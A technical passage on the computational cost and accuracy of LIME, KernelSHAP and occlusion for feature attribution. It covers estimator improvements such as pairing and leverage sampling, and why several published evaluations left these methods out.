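For a 20-word text, LIME by default makes about 240 times as many model calls as occlusion, and KernelSHAP makes about 100 times as many. For 200 words, the ratios fall to 25 and 12. Occlusion needs more calls once the number of units reaches the other method's default sample count, which is 1,000 for LIME on images and 25 for either method in Captum. With SHAP's automatic setting, occlusion never needs more calls, because KernelSHAP's calls grow twice as fast as occlusion's as units are added.

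LIME can use fewer model calls than there are units only by adding an assumption, usually that most units don't matter. Its linear formula has $d + 1$ coefficients for $d$ units, so 200 units give 201 coefficients, too many for 25 outputs to determine. By default, Captum's LIME makes this assumption by fitting a lasso. Captum's worked examples use 200 samples for 16 units, far more than the default number of samples.

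SHAP makes a similar assumption even with thousands of samples. Since version 0.47.0, its KernelSHAP has kept only 10 features by default, so 190 words of a 200-word text receive a score of zero. Earlier versions used a statistical criterion to choose the number of features when the sample covered less than a fifth of the possible coalitions, and kept all features otherwise. Two studies that used KernelSHAP with default settings may therefore have tested rather different methods.

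### What multiplies the count

The table assumes one call for each coalition. If the replacement values come from 100 rows of background data, explaining 20 units with KernelSHAP takes 208,800 calls instead of 2,088. SHAP's documentation suggests using a single reference value or a small summary of the data for larger problems. The R package *kernelshap* returns exact values for up to 8 features by default. With 8 features there are 256 coalitions, so its default background sample of 200 rows brings the total to about 51,000 calls.

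Background data also increases the number of model calls occlusion needs. With the same 100 rows, occlusion needs 2,001 calls for 20 units, so the ratio of calls between the methods hardly changes. The ratio changes a great deal if an evaluator uses a background sample for KernelSHAP but a fixed replacement, such as zero, for occlusion.

Generated text also multiplies the number of model calls. A language model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same altered prompt, so $v(S)$ is an average over repeated runs. Each run is also slow, because the model produces one token at a time. If the interface provides probabilities, the analyst can avoid both repeated runs and token-by-token generation by keeping the original answer fixed and computing its log-probability for each altered prompt.

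When repeated runs are unavoidable, removing many units at once can reduce the effect of random outputs on the scores. Suppose the result of a single call varies with standard deviation $s$, and 2,100 calls are available for 20 units. Occlusion can run each of its 21 inputs 100 times. Each score is the difference between two averages, so its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{2/100}$, or $0.14s$. If LIME uses the same 2,100 calls on coin-flip masks and weights them equally, every call contributes to every score, and the random outputs add a standard deviation of only about $s\sqrt{4/2100}$, or $0.04s$. LIME's scores also vary with the choice of masks, so it has the advantage only when the randomness of the output is the larger problem.

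### How the error shrinks

The original KernelSHAP estimator is hard to analyse because it uses the same sample to estimate both the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ in the solution given earlier, so Covert and Lee built a version that calculates $A$ exactly and estimates only $b$. They showed that this version is unbiased and that its variance falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples. The original's variance fell at the same rate in their experiments. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many calls.

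In practice the unbiased version was much worse, needing about 30 times as many samples as the original to reach the same error on a census dataset. An additive model, in which each unit adds a fixed amount to the output, shows why. For such a model, $v(z) - v(\emptyset)$ is exactly the sum of the scores of the units present, and the original fit recovers those scores from any sample that determines them. If unit $i$ happens to appear too often in the sample, the estimates of $A$ and $b$ are both off in the same way and the errors cancel. The unbiased version calculates $A$ exactly, so the error in $b$ is no longer cancelled.

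Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation among the scores falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the highest and lowest score. The program can use the $1/n$ rate to forecast how many samples this will take. If the largest standard deviation is 4 per cent of the gap after 1,000 samples, reaching 1 per cent will take about 16,000 in total. In their tests, the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as samples accumulated.

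The rule fails when the true scores are nearly equal. In the four-word text used earlier, where one or more of A, B and C add 0.6 in total and D adds 0.2, all four Shapley values are 0.2. As the estimates converge, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks along with the standard deviation, so the ratio never settles below 1 per cent. A fixed tolerance in units of the model's output would avoid this.

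LIME's variance also falls at a rate of about $1/n$, but its scores converge to the coefficients of its own weighted regression rather than to Shapley values. Weighting the copies reduces the effective sample size, which is usually calculated as $(\sum \pi)^2 / \sum \pi^2$, where $\pi$ is the weight of each copy. For LIME's 5,000 copies of a long text at the default kernel width, it is about 3,300.

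For images, the effective number of copies depends on how the program measures distance. Tan and colleagues found severe instability because they used straight-line distance, with which a few copies determine the whole fit. LIME's documentation now lists cosine distance as the default for images. With cosine distance, a copy missing half its super-pixels has about half the weight of the original, and with 40 super-pixels the effective number is more than 90 per cent of the copies. A run with the documented settings should therefore be considerably more stable than their results suggest.

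### Pairing each coalition with its complement

The most effective improvement to KernelSHAP that takes little extra computation is to run each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the units it leaves out. Covert and Lee found on four datasets that the original KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples without this pairing as with it, and 9 times as many on average.

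In a small run on the four-word text, KernelSHAP sampled three coalitions (only A, only B and only D) and gave scores of 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2. Adding the three complements changed the scores to 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0.2. This raised the number of calls from five to eight and reduced the total squared error from 0.96 to 0.06.

The reason remained unclear until Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved a general result. Any value function is the sum of two parts:

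$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}$$

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement. Its Shapley values are all zero, so Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In an unpaired sample, the regression also fits the even part, which acts as noise. In a paired sample, the regression separates into two independent problems, one for each part, and the even one does not affect the scores.

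In the example, the model outputs 0.6 for A alone and 0.8 for the other three words. The odd part for A is half the difference, −0.1. The even part is the average, 0.7, which pairing removes.

Fumagalli and colleagues credit Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) with an earlier special case. When no interaction involves more than two units, paired KernelSHAP recovers the Shapley values exactly once it has enough coalitions to determine the scores. The four-word text has an interaction among three words, so its paired scores are still wrong.

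With pairing, $m$ model calls give only $m/2$ independent comparisons, and no theorem guarantees an improvement for every model. Unpaired sampling was still worse on every dataset that Fumagalli and colleagues tested.

Another way of estimating Shapley values is to add the units one by one in a random order, then in the reverse order. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares this with paired KernelSHAP on a model with 10 features. For the same number of samples, adding units one by one gave estimates with a smaller standard deviation. However, each sample takes 20 model calls, while a KernelSHAP pair takes 2, so KernelSHAP is preferable when model calls account for most of the computation.

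### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their regression weights. This is a sensible guess, but statistical theory gives better grounds for sampling the rows of a regression by leverage, which measures how much the fit depends on each row. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, proved that the leverage of a coalition of size $s$ is $1/\binom{d}{s}$. Sampling by leverage therefore means choosing a size from 1 to $d - 1$ with equal probability, then choosing a coalition of that size at random. With 20 units, about 5 per cent of the draws leave out exactly one unit, compared with 15 per cent under KernelSHAP. The regression then reweights the draws so that it still estimates the Shapley values.

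Their method, Leverage SHAP, comes with a guarantee. With a number of calls on the order of $d \log d + d/\epsilon$, the estimated scores fit the full set of coalitions almost as well as the true Shapley values do, with a squared error at most $1 + \epsilon$ times as large. This holds with any fixed probability the user chooses, and a higher probability needs more calls. A second result turns the guarantee into a bound on the scores themselves:

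$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ holds the true Shapley values and $\tilde\phi$ the estimates. The ratio $\gamma$ is the weighted squared error of the linear fit at the true values, divided by the variance of those values across the units. The bound is therefore weak if the units interact strongly or if their Shapley values are close together. For the four-word text, the variance is zero, so the bound does not apply.

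KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, but later work supplied one. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits the error into a leading term and a remainder, and finds that on the order of $d \log^4 d$ calls for KernelSHAP and $d \log^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP are enough for the leading term to dominate. Both grow far more slowly than $2^d$, so a useful estimate does not need an exponential number of calls. But the bounds leave out constant factors, so a user cannot work out from them whether 500 calls or 5,000 will be enough.

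Measured errors are a better guide. Musco and Witter tested tree-based models, for which a special algorithm can quickly calculate exact Shapley values, on eight tabular datasets. They allowed 10 model calls per unit and divided the squared error by the sum of the squared true scores. On the Communities data, the mean result was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the SHAP library's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 34, 15 and 12 per cent of the size of the scores. Across the datasets, Leverage SHAP had roughly half the squared error of the SHAP library's version.

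Most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP on these data came from pairing coalitions and avoiding repeated ones, which the SHAP library already does. Captum's documentation describes drawing each coalition independently and mentions neither feature. Testing KernelSHAP through Captum with 25 samples therefore means using a weak estimator with very few samples, so a bad result is little evidence about Shapley values themselves.

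### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

A linear formula describes most models only roughly, so newer estimators fit more flexible functions to the sampled outputs. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits either a linear formula or an ensemble of decision trees, computes the Shapley values of the fitted model, and uses sampling to correct for the remaining misfit. The linear version performs about as well as Leverage SHAP. With enough samples, the tree version can reduce the error by several orders of magnitude if trees fit the value function well.

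OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, combines this idea with their result on pairing. It samples pairs, uses decision trees to find the most important interactions, and then fits only terms from the odd part. They compared eleven estimators on eight models with about 100 coalitions per unit, and OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5. For a model of cancer data with 30 features, its mean squared error was about an eighth of Leverage SHAP's.

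The gains were smaller on neural networks. For a sentiment classifier reading 14 tokens, the mean squared error was 0.000077 for Leverage SHAP, 0.000046 for OddSHAP and 0.000031 for the regression-adjusted tree method. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.009, 0.007 and 0.006 in units of the model's output, and few users would notice the differences.

Results on tree-based models can transfer poorly to other models. Another method in the comparison, which assumes that no five or more units interact, had the lowest error on the cancer data, but its error on the sentiment classifier was about 35 times that of OddSHAP. Most accuracy tests of Shapley estimators use tree-based models because exact Shapley values are easy to obtain for them, so these tests may understate the error on language models.

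All these methods decide how to sample before they see any output. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses coalitions as it goes. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outputs of untried coalitions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then evaluates the pair of coalitions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version of this method could take hours or days for its own calculations, and ShapleyOG cuts that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. Given equal total time, it beats methods with fixed sampling once a single evaluation takes a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. For a faster model, it is better to use the time to evaluate more random coalitions.

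On a short text, all of these estimators need far more model calls than occlusion. Leverage SHAP, at 10 calls per unit, needs about ten times as many, and the experiments with OddSHAP used about a hundred times as many. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on whether a Shapley value is a better answer than an occlusion score.

### What each score averages over

*Explaining by Removing* treats occlusion and the Shapley value as different ways to summarise $v$. Each averages a unit's effect over different contexts. So does the regression that weights all coalitions equally, whose scores are called Banzhaf values. Covert and Lee note that changing the weights in the regression produces a different known score.

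The contexts differ greatly even for a modest number of units. With 20 units, each unit has 19 others that may be present or missing:

| Score | Weight on contexts with at most 1 of the 19 missing | Weight on contexts with 5 to 14 missing |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 10% | 50% |
| Banzhaf value | 0.004% | 98% |

Occlusion describes the model's behaviour on inputs very close to the original, while the Shapley value gives half its weight to inputs with a quarter to three quarters of the other units missing. If the model behaves strangely on these damaged inputs, the Shapley value accurately reflects behaviour the user may not care about. But if several units can substitute for one another, only the damaged inputs show what those units contribute.

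### No linear formula fits everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, all approximate the model with a simple function in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. The paper also proves what it calls a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any function of the same simple kind could achieve.

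For the four-word text, the smallest worst-case error any linear formula can achieve is 0.2. Occlusion's scores predict the output exactly for the full text and whenever a single word is missing, but when A, B and C are all missing they predict 0.8, while the model's output is 0.2. The Shapley values predict that last case exactly but are off by 0.2 when only A is missing. Both sets of scores are valid, but occlusion's are better for finding out what happens when one word disappears, and the Shapley values for finding out what happens when all the praise disappears.

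The theorem doesn't apply if the model is linear in the chosen units, because one formula then fits everywhere. When it does apply, one method can still be clearly better than another for a given purpose, once the user has specified the neighbourhood of interest.

On tabular data, LIME's bins are another problem, even when the model is linear. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives formulas for the scores that LIME gives to such a model. The scores are proportional to the model's true slopes, but a poor choice of settings can make LIME miss a column that matters.

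This can happen because LIME groups each column's values into bins, which by default are quarters of the data. For a linear model and independently sampled columns, a column's score is its slope times the difference between the column's average inside the bin containing the explained row and its average outside that bin. If a column is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the model's output equals that column, a row in the top quarter receives a score of 1.69 and a row just above the median receives 0.43, although the slope is 1 for both. With five equal bins, a row in the middle bin would score zero, because the column's average is the same inside and outside that bin. More samples would not help, because these are the values to which the scores converge.

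### Where Shapley values mislead

Even when Shapley values are accurate, users can draw wrong conclusions from them about common questions. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods that satisfy efficiency and additivity, as Shapley values do. For sufficiently flexible kinds of model, including neural networks, the scores from these methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. One such inference is whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, which matters to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change.

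Suppose, for example, that a model's only input is income, and that it gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of approval and the background applicants an average of 0.6. Efficiency requires the score for income to be the difference, 0.3. The score is the same whether a slightly larger income would raise or lower the applicant's probability, so it contains no information about the slope.

Occlusion has the same problem in this example, because with one column and the same replacement rule, it also gives a score of 0.3. The theorem does not cover occlusion or LIME, because neither satisfies efficiency, but that is not evidence that they would succeed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it directly. For the rejected applicant, this means raising the income in the application and looking at the new output, which takes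 one more model call.

The theorem shows what can happen in a flexible class of models, but not how often trained models behave this way. If a model's output rises steadily with income, the sign of the score does show whether this applicant's income is helping. However, the user needs some reason other than the scores to believe that the model is well behaved in this sense.

In *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) use logic to criticize Shapley values. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values alone guarantee the prediction. They found classifiers for which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero.

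A model with only two yes/no columns shows both failures. Its output is 1 whenever the first column is "yes". When the first column is "no", the output is 4 if the second is "no" and 0 if it is "yes". Take an input with "yes" in both columns, and replace missing values with "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The first column alone guarantees the output of 1, so the second is irrelevant. The value function is 1.5 when both columns are missing, 1 when only the first is present, 0.5 when only the second is present, and 1 when both are present. The relevant first column therefore has a Shapley value of 0, and the irrelevant second column has a Shapley value of −0.5.

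A defender of Shapley values can answer that −0.5 is correct as an average change in expected output. Learning the second column first lowers the expected output by 1, and learning it last changes nothing. On this view, the mistake is to read the score as a measure of whether the column helps guarantee the prediction. *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the coalition guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the first column in the example scores 1 and the second scores 0. This corrects the scores, but finding out whether a coalition guarantees a prediction can require checking every possible replacement, which is infeasible for most black-box models.

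Occlusion gives the two columns scores of 0.5 and 0, so here it identifies the relevant one. It never gives a non-zero score to an irrelevant unit. Such a unit belongs to no minimal set that guarantees the prediction, so the remaining units must contain such a set, and removing the unit cannot change the output. However, occlusion can give a relevant unit a score of zero, as it does in the four-word text. There, D together with any one of A, B and C guarantees the output of 0.8. All four words are therefore relevant, but occlusion gives a non-zero score only to D, the only word in all three pairs.

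## Recorded costs and the decision to leave the methods out

A model call can take microseconds for a small decision tree and seconds for a large language model, so call counts alone don't show how long an explanation takes. Recorded runs give a better idea, and they help show whether the evaluators who left out LIME or KernelSHAP needed to do so to save computation.

### Two expensive studies

Business researchers often treat SHAP and LIME scores as evidence about the data behind a model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested this assumption on 81 artificial datasets with 10, 20 or 30 columns. They trained 22 models on each dataset, and for each model they explained 100 test rows and six altered versions of each row. Each method therefore required 700 explanations per model, or about 1.25 million in total.

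A LIME explanation took about 0.1 seconds. A SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds for the 12 gradient-boosted tree models per dataset and about 90 seconds for the other ten models, which were of mixed types. With 30 parallel processes on an 80-core server, LIME took just over an hour and SHAP took 27.6 days. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for explaining only 100 rows per dataset. At the same rate, SHAP would have taken about 276 days for a full test set of 1,000 rows.

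The choice of background data probably explains most of the gap. LIME used 1,000 altered copies of each row, while SHAP filled in missing values from 500 background rows. Wang and colleagues do not name the SHAP algorithm they ran. If it was KernelSHAP with its automatic setting, it needed 2,088 coalitions to explain each row of 20 columns, or 1,044,000 model calls, about 1,000 times as many as LIME. The recorded times differ by a factor of 300 to 900. With a single background row, KernelSHAP would have needed only about twice as many calls as LIME.

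Wang and colleagues also tried 2,000 background rows and found no significant change in their results, so a smaller background might have worked as well, though they did not test one. They could have avoided sampling for the tree models by using the exact algorithm for trees.

Each call takes far more computation with a language model. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Each adjective was a unit, and the output was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The main experiment used 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, or 57,000 calls per model. With five models and two follow-up experiments, the total was about 1,425,000 calls.

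Malmqvist calls the 200 coalitions a "practical compromise". That is two calls per adjective, whereas the SHAP library's automatic setting would have drawn 2,248 coalitions. The strongest adjectives still passed a significance test, but the estimates for middling ones were noisier. The published code also includes a script for correcting scores above 1,000. A true Shapley value cannot exceed 1 when the output is 0 or 1, so the regression may sometimes have been unstable.

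Occlusion would have needed 101 calls per question, about half as many, but it would have given a non-zero score only to an adjective whose removal from the full list of 100 changed whether the answer was correct.

The follow-up experiments used 80 per cent of the calls, and most of those were avoidable. They involved only five adjectives at a time, which form at most 32 coalitions, yet Malmqvist drew 100 coalitions per question. Running all 32 once would have given exact Shapley values and reduced the follow-ups from 1,140,000 calls to 364,800 at most. Repeating a coalition helps only if the model's answers to the same prompt vary.

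### Why occlusion is sometimes slower than LIME

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, trained a neural network to produce explanations in a single pass and compared its speed with that of existing methods. They timed 12 combinations of model and data on graphics processors (GPUs). Seven of them show the range, with average times in milliseconds per input:

| Model and data | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
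|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs | 185.7 | 137.3 | 69.6 |
| EfficientNet, photographs | 72.4 | 100.8 | 71.6 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 10.9 | 59.1 | 152.9 |
| LSTM, news articles | 61.7 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.5 |
| Transformer, news articles | 25.7 | 112.4 | 107.0 |
| Small network, table of wholesale customers | 0.3 | 22.4 | 49.4 |

Occlusion was faster than LIME in 10 of the 12 combinations. Both exceptions involved ResNet50, an image classifier. KernelSHAP was faster than occlusion in all six image combinations and slower in all six with text or tables.

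The number of units explains part of this. For images, Guo and colleagues slid a 50-pixel square across the picture in steps of 25 pixels. On a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the square has 64 positions, so occlusion takes about 65 calls. LIME and KernelSHAP used only ten altered copies each. LIME was faster on ResNet50 because it made less than a sixth as many calls, but it still saved only about a quarter of the time.

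Some of LIME's extra time is also spent outside the model. The table of wholesale customers has seven columns, so occlusion needs eight model calls. LIME, with ten copies, needs only slightly more, but it took 77 times as long. The model is tiny, so almost all of LIME's time must have gone into creating the copies, fitting the regression and other overhead. With a large language model, the same overhead would be a tiny share of the running time.

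Batching can also reverse which method is faster, because a GPU can often process several altered inputs together in little more time than it needs for one. LIME and KernelSHAP ran five altered inputs at a time on images but only one at a time on text and tables.

Some of the occlusion times make sense only if occlusion ran in large batches too. Guo and colleagues list a length of 200 tokens for the film reviews that the transformer read. Occluding all the tokens in a review, one at a time, took a total of 0.6 milliseconds, only about two and a half times as long as computing one gradient. Some 200 calls run one after another could not have finished that quickly. For the LSTM, a recurrent network, they list 500 tokens for reviews and 300 for news articles, but occlusion was almost six times faster on the reviews. The program may have processed many reviews together and divided the time among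 them. Guo and colleagues do not discuss these differences.

Guo and colleagues timed LIME and KernelSHAP with ten samples, even for a text of 200 tokens, where the SHAP library's automatic setting would use 2,448. They give no reason for choosing ten, and they used the same setting in their faithfulness comparison. They kept Score-CAM, a method for image networks, in the comparison even though it took 4.2 seconds per photograph on ResNet50, about 30 times as long as LIME, so they did not exclude methods merely for being slow.

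### The retraining test

When evaluators test faithfulness by removing parts of the input, the model may fail simply because the altered inputs are unlike its training data. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy for images called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator removes the highest-scored parts from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its performance. If the scores identify useful information, performance should fall further than when the evaluator removes the same number of parts at random.

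Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and corrected a weakness. If a review reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." and the evaluator masks "great" because the scores single it out, a new model can still learn the sentiment from "liked". Performance then stays high even if the scores described the first model correctly. In their version, Recursive ROAR, the evaluator computes new scores from the retrained model before masking more words. "Liked" should then score highly and be masked next.

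Madsen and colleagues masked another 10 per cent of the tokens in each round and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They would have preferred to mask one token at a time, but each step requires a new model, so they did this only for the first ten tokens. The step size can greatly affect the result. On one set of artificial questions, with gradient scores, masking ten tokens one by one reduced performance to 30 per cent, while masking about 30 tokens at once reduced it only to 65 per cent.

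The test has two other limitations. Every round trains a new model, so the result describes a type of model on a task rather than the model someone wants to explain. The scores also explain the correct label, so masking can reveal that label. If the evaluator masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, the word becomes a sign of a positive review. The new model can use this, which makes the scores look less faithful than they are.

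### Was KernelSHAP too expensive to include?

An ordinary removal test needs explanations only for the test examples the evaluator chooses. The retraining test also needs them for every training example, and the recursive version needs new ones at each masking level. Madsen and colleagues write that it "would not be feasible" for SHAP because of SHAP's exponential complexity.

SNLI, the largest of their eight datasets, has 549,367 training examples, each labelled by whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The texts to be scored average 16 tokens, but the figures below are based on 20 units per text. A gradient is counted as three model calls because the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass.

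| Method | Calls per example | Calls per masking level |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1.6 million |
| Occlusion | 21 | 11.5 million |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 82 million |
| KernelSHAP, 10 calls per unit | 200 | 110 million |
| KernelSHAP, automatic setting | 2,088 | 1.15 billion |
| LIME, library default | 5,000 | 2.75 billion |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 576 billion |

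Only the exact calculation in the last row grows exponentially, but KernelSHAP still needs 1.15 billion calls for one masking level, about 800 times as many as Malmqvist made in the whole study of adjectives. Nine masking levels and five seeds would require up to 52 billion. Madsen and colleagues therefore had a good reason to avoid KernelSHAP at this setting, although it was not the reason they gave.

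Madsen and colleagues could have run KernelSHAP with a smaller budget. They did run integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at 50 points between an empty input and the real one. KernelSHAP with 200 calls per example, or ten per unit, would have needed only about a third more computation than integrated gradients. Musco and Witter found typical errors of 12 to 34 per cent on one dataset at ten calls per unit, so the scores would have been noisy but probably good enough to include.

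The recorded times support this estimate. On film reviews with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, the run with random masking took 8 minutes, which covered training but no explanations. The run with integrated gradients took 2 hours and 10 minutes, so computing the scores took about 15 times as long as everything else. Three passes of training take as much compute as nine calls per example, and integrated gradients takes 150 calls, which predicts a ratio of about 17. At the same speed, KernelSHAP's automatic setting would take about 33 hours to score the reviews, compared with two for integrated gradients. That is a lot of computing time for a comparison across many datasets and seeds, but it is feasible for one dataset.

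The computation required is an even weaker explanation for leaving out occlusion. On SNLI, occlusion needs about a seventh as much computation as integrated gradients. Madsen and colleagues say they chose measures that were common and practical to compute for every example. Occlusion meets both conditions on short sentences, and they describe earlier work that compared it with attention, but they give no reason for omitting it.

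Long texts may have influenced the decision. The hospital records in one of their datasets average about 2,200 tokens, so occlusion needs about 2,200 calls per record, while integrated gradients still needs the equivalent of 150. But this is an inference. They do not discuss LIME as a candidate either, so any explanation for its absence is also an inference.

### Explaining only the test set

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found a way to avoid retraining. When they fine-tune the model, they leave half the examples in each batch intact. In each of the other examples, they mask a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. This trains the model to handle masked tokens, so an evaluator can later mask tokens without giving it unfamiliar inputs. They also run a statistical check that the masked inputs resemble those from training.

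Only the test examples now need explanations. SNLI's test set has 9,824 examples. For a test set of that size, again assuming 20 units, KernelSHAP's automatic setting would take about 20.5 million calls per masking level instead of 1.15 billion, and occlusion would take about 206,000.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use only measures that are "feasible to compute on the entire test dataset". Their list includes occlusion and several gradient-based methods, but not LIME or KernelSHAP. They do not say that either required too much computation, and another method on the list makes that explanation doubtful, though their criterion might suggest it.

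That method, which Zhou and Shah proposed in 2023, uses beam search to look directly for the masking order that gives the best result on the faithfulness test. In the usual form of beam search, the program first masks each token alone and keeps the $B$ best choices. It then tries adding each remaining token to each of those, keeps the best $B$ again, and repeats this until no tokens remain. For $T$ tokens, this takes on the order of $B \times T^2$ calls.

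With 10 beams and 20 tokens, the beam search takes exactly 1,920 calls. The formula gives about 4,000 because it doesn't account for fewer tokens remaining after each step. KernelSHAP's automatic setting takes a similar number, 2,088. For a text of 200 tokens, the beam search needs about 199,000 calls and KernelSHAP needs 2,448.

The number of calls could justify leaving KernelSHAP out for short texts but not for long ones. The test recomputes the scores after each round of masking, while one beam search produces a complete order. If the evaluator runs the search only once, KernelSHAP needs more calls than the search on short texts, about 11,800 over all rounds for 20 tokens. For 200 tokens, it needs about 22,700, roughly a ninth as many as the search.

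An evaluator could also explain only a random sample of the test set. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, 1,000 examples estimate its accuracy with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect large differences between methods. The retraining test cannot be reduced in this way, because the new model needs a full set of masked training examples.

The omission is especially unfortunate because these models suit LIME and KernelSHAP unusually well. Both methods remove many words at once, and the usual objection that the model has never seen such damaged text does not apply here. Madsen and colleagues argue that masking-based explanations are valid only with their kind of fine-tuning, and they found that such explanations were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones. Testing LIME and KernelSHAP on the same models would have shown whether removing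 many words at once improves on removing one.

### LIME without KernelSHAP

The list of methods in *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) is harder to explain by computational cost. The paper proposes a method for language models that generate text. It repeatedly replaces a random 30 per cent of the prompt's tokens with words that RoBERTa predicts, and measures the change in the probability of the next token (the target). If the probability falls, the replaced tokens gain importance and the others lose it. The process stops when the target stays among the model's top three predictions after the method has replaced the least important 70 per cent of the prompt.

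Zhao and Shan compare ReAGent with LIME, three methods that use gradients, and three that use attention weights, on six language models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They do not include KernelSHAP or ordinary occlusion. They measure faithfulness with softened versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly blank out parts of each token's numerical representation according to the token's score. They report that ReAGent was consistently the most faithful.

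The only reason they state for excluding a method is that it requires changes to the model, such as extra fine-tuning. KernelSHAP and occlusion require no such changes. The prompts average 35 to 50 tokens, so KernelSHAP's automatic setting would take up to about 2,150 calls per generated token, less than half of LIME's default of 5,000. Occlusion would take at most about 51 calls per generated token.

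Gradient SHAP, one of the three gradient methods, computes gradients at random points between the input and a baseline. Despite the shared name, its results are therefore weak evidence of how well KernelSHAP would perform.

The absence of occlusion leaves a larger gap, because occlusion is the method most similar to ReAGent. Both replace words and record the change in probability, but ReAGent replaces many words at once and uses RoBERTa to choose the replacements. Testing occlusion with the same replacements would have shown which of these differences matters. If the replacements account for most of the improvement, a user could get much of the benefit from occlusion with about 50 calls and a better replacement rule.

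### What the omissions cost the reader

None of these evaluators excludes LIME or KernelSHAP on the ground that its scores are unfaithful, so their absence is not evidence against them.

A severely reduced budget can be more misleading than an omission. Explaining fewer inputs makes the average result less certain but leaves each explanation as good as before, whereas drawing fewer altered copies makes the explanations worse. KernelSHAP ranked low with ten samples on some of the models that Guo and colleagues tested, but this is little evidence against Shapley values. Malmqvist also used a small budget, but states it alongside the total cost and warns that some estimates are noisy, so readers can take this into account.

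Leaving out LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion most affects people who use closed models. All four methods in the retraining study by Madsen and colleagues need attention weights or gradients, which these users cannot obtain, so they cannot use its results to choose between the three omitted methods. Many others also depend on these methods. Wang and colleagues found more than a thousand papers containing "SHAP" or "LIME" in business-related fields.

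Readers cannot fill the gap with results from another model either. On the retraining study's faithfulness scale, 0 means that masking tokens by importance score does no more damage than masking them at random, and 100 means that performance drops immediately to its level with every token masked. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 57 with RoBERTa, the best result of the methods tested on that model. With an LSTM it scored −14, which was the worst result and worse than random masking. A good or bad result for LIME on one model is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on another.

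## Experiments with cheaper versions

Sampling coalitions in complementary pairs or by leverage reduces the number of model calls that KernelSHAP needs, but every new prediction still requires a new set of calls. Researchers have tried to avoid most of these calls by training a second network to output the scores, explaining a model that takes less computation to run, starting with larger units, or using the model's internal structure. Others have reduced the computation that occlusion needs, because even $d + 1$ calls are a lot when the input is a long document and the model is large.

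### Training a network to output the scores

FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains a neural network, the explainer, to output all the scores for an input in a single pass. The obvious training data would be inputs paired with their true Shapley values, but computing those values is the expense that FastSHAP is meant to avoid. Jethani and colleagues instead train the explainer on KernelSHAP's own regression error:

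$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

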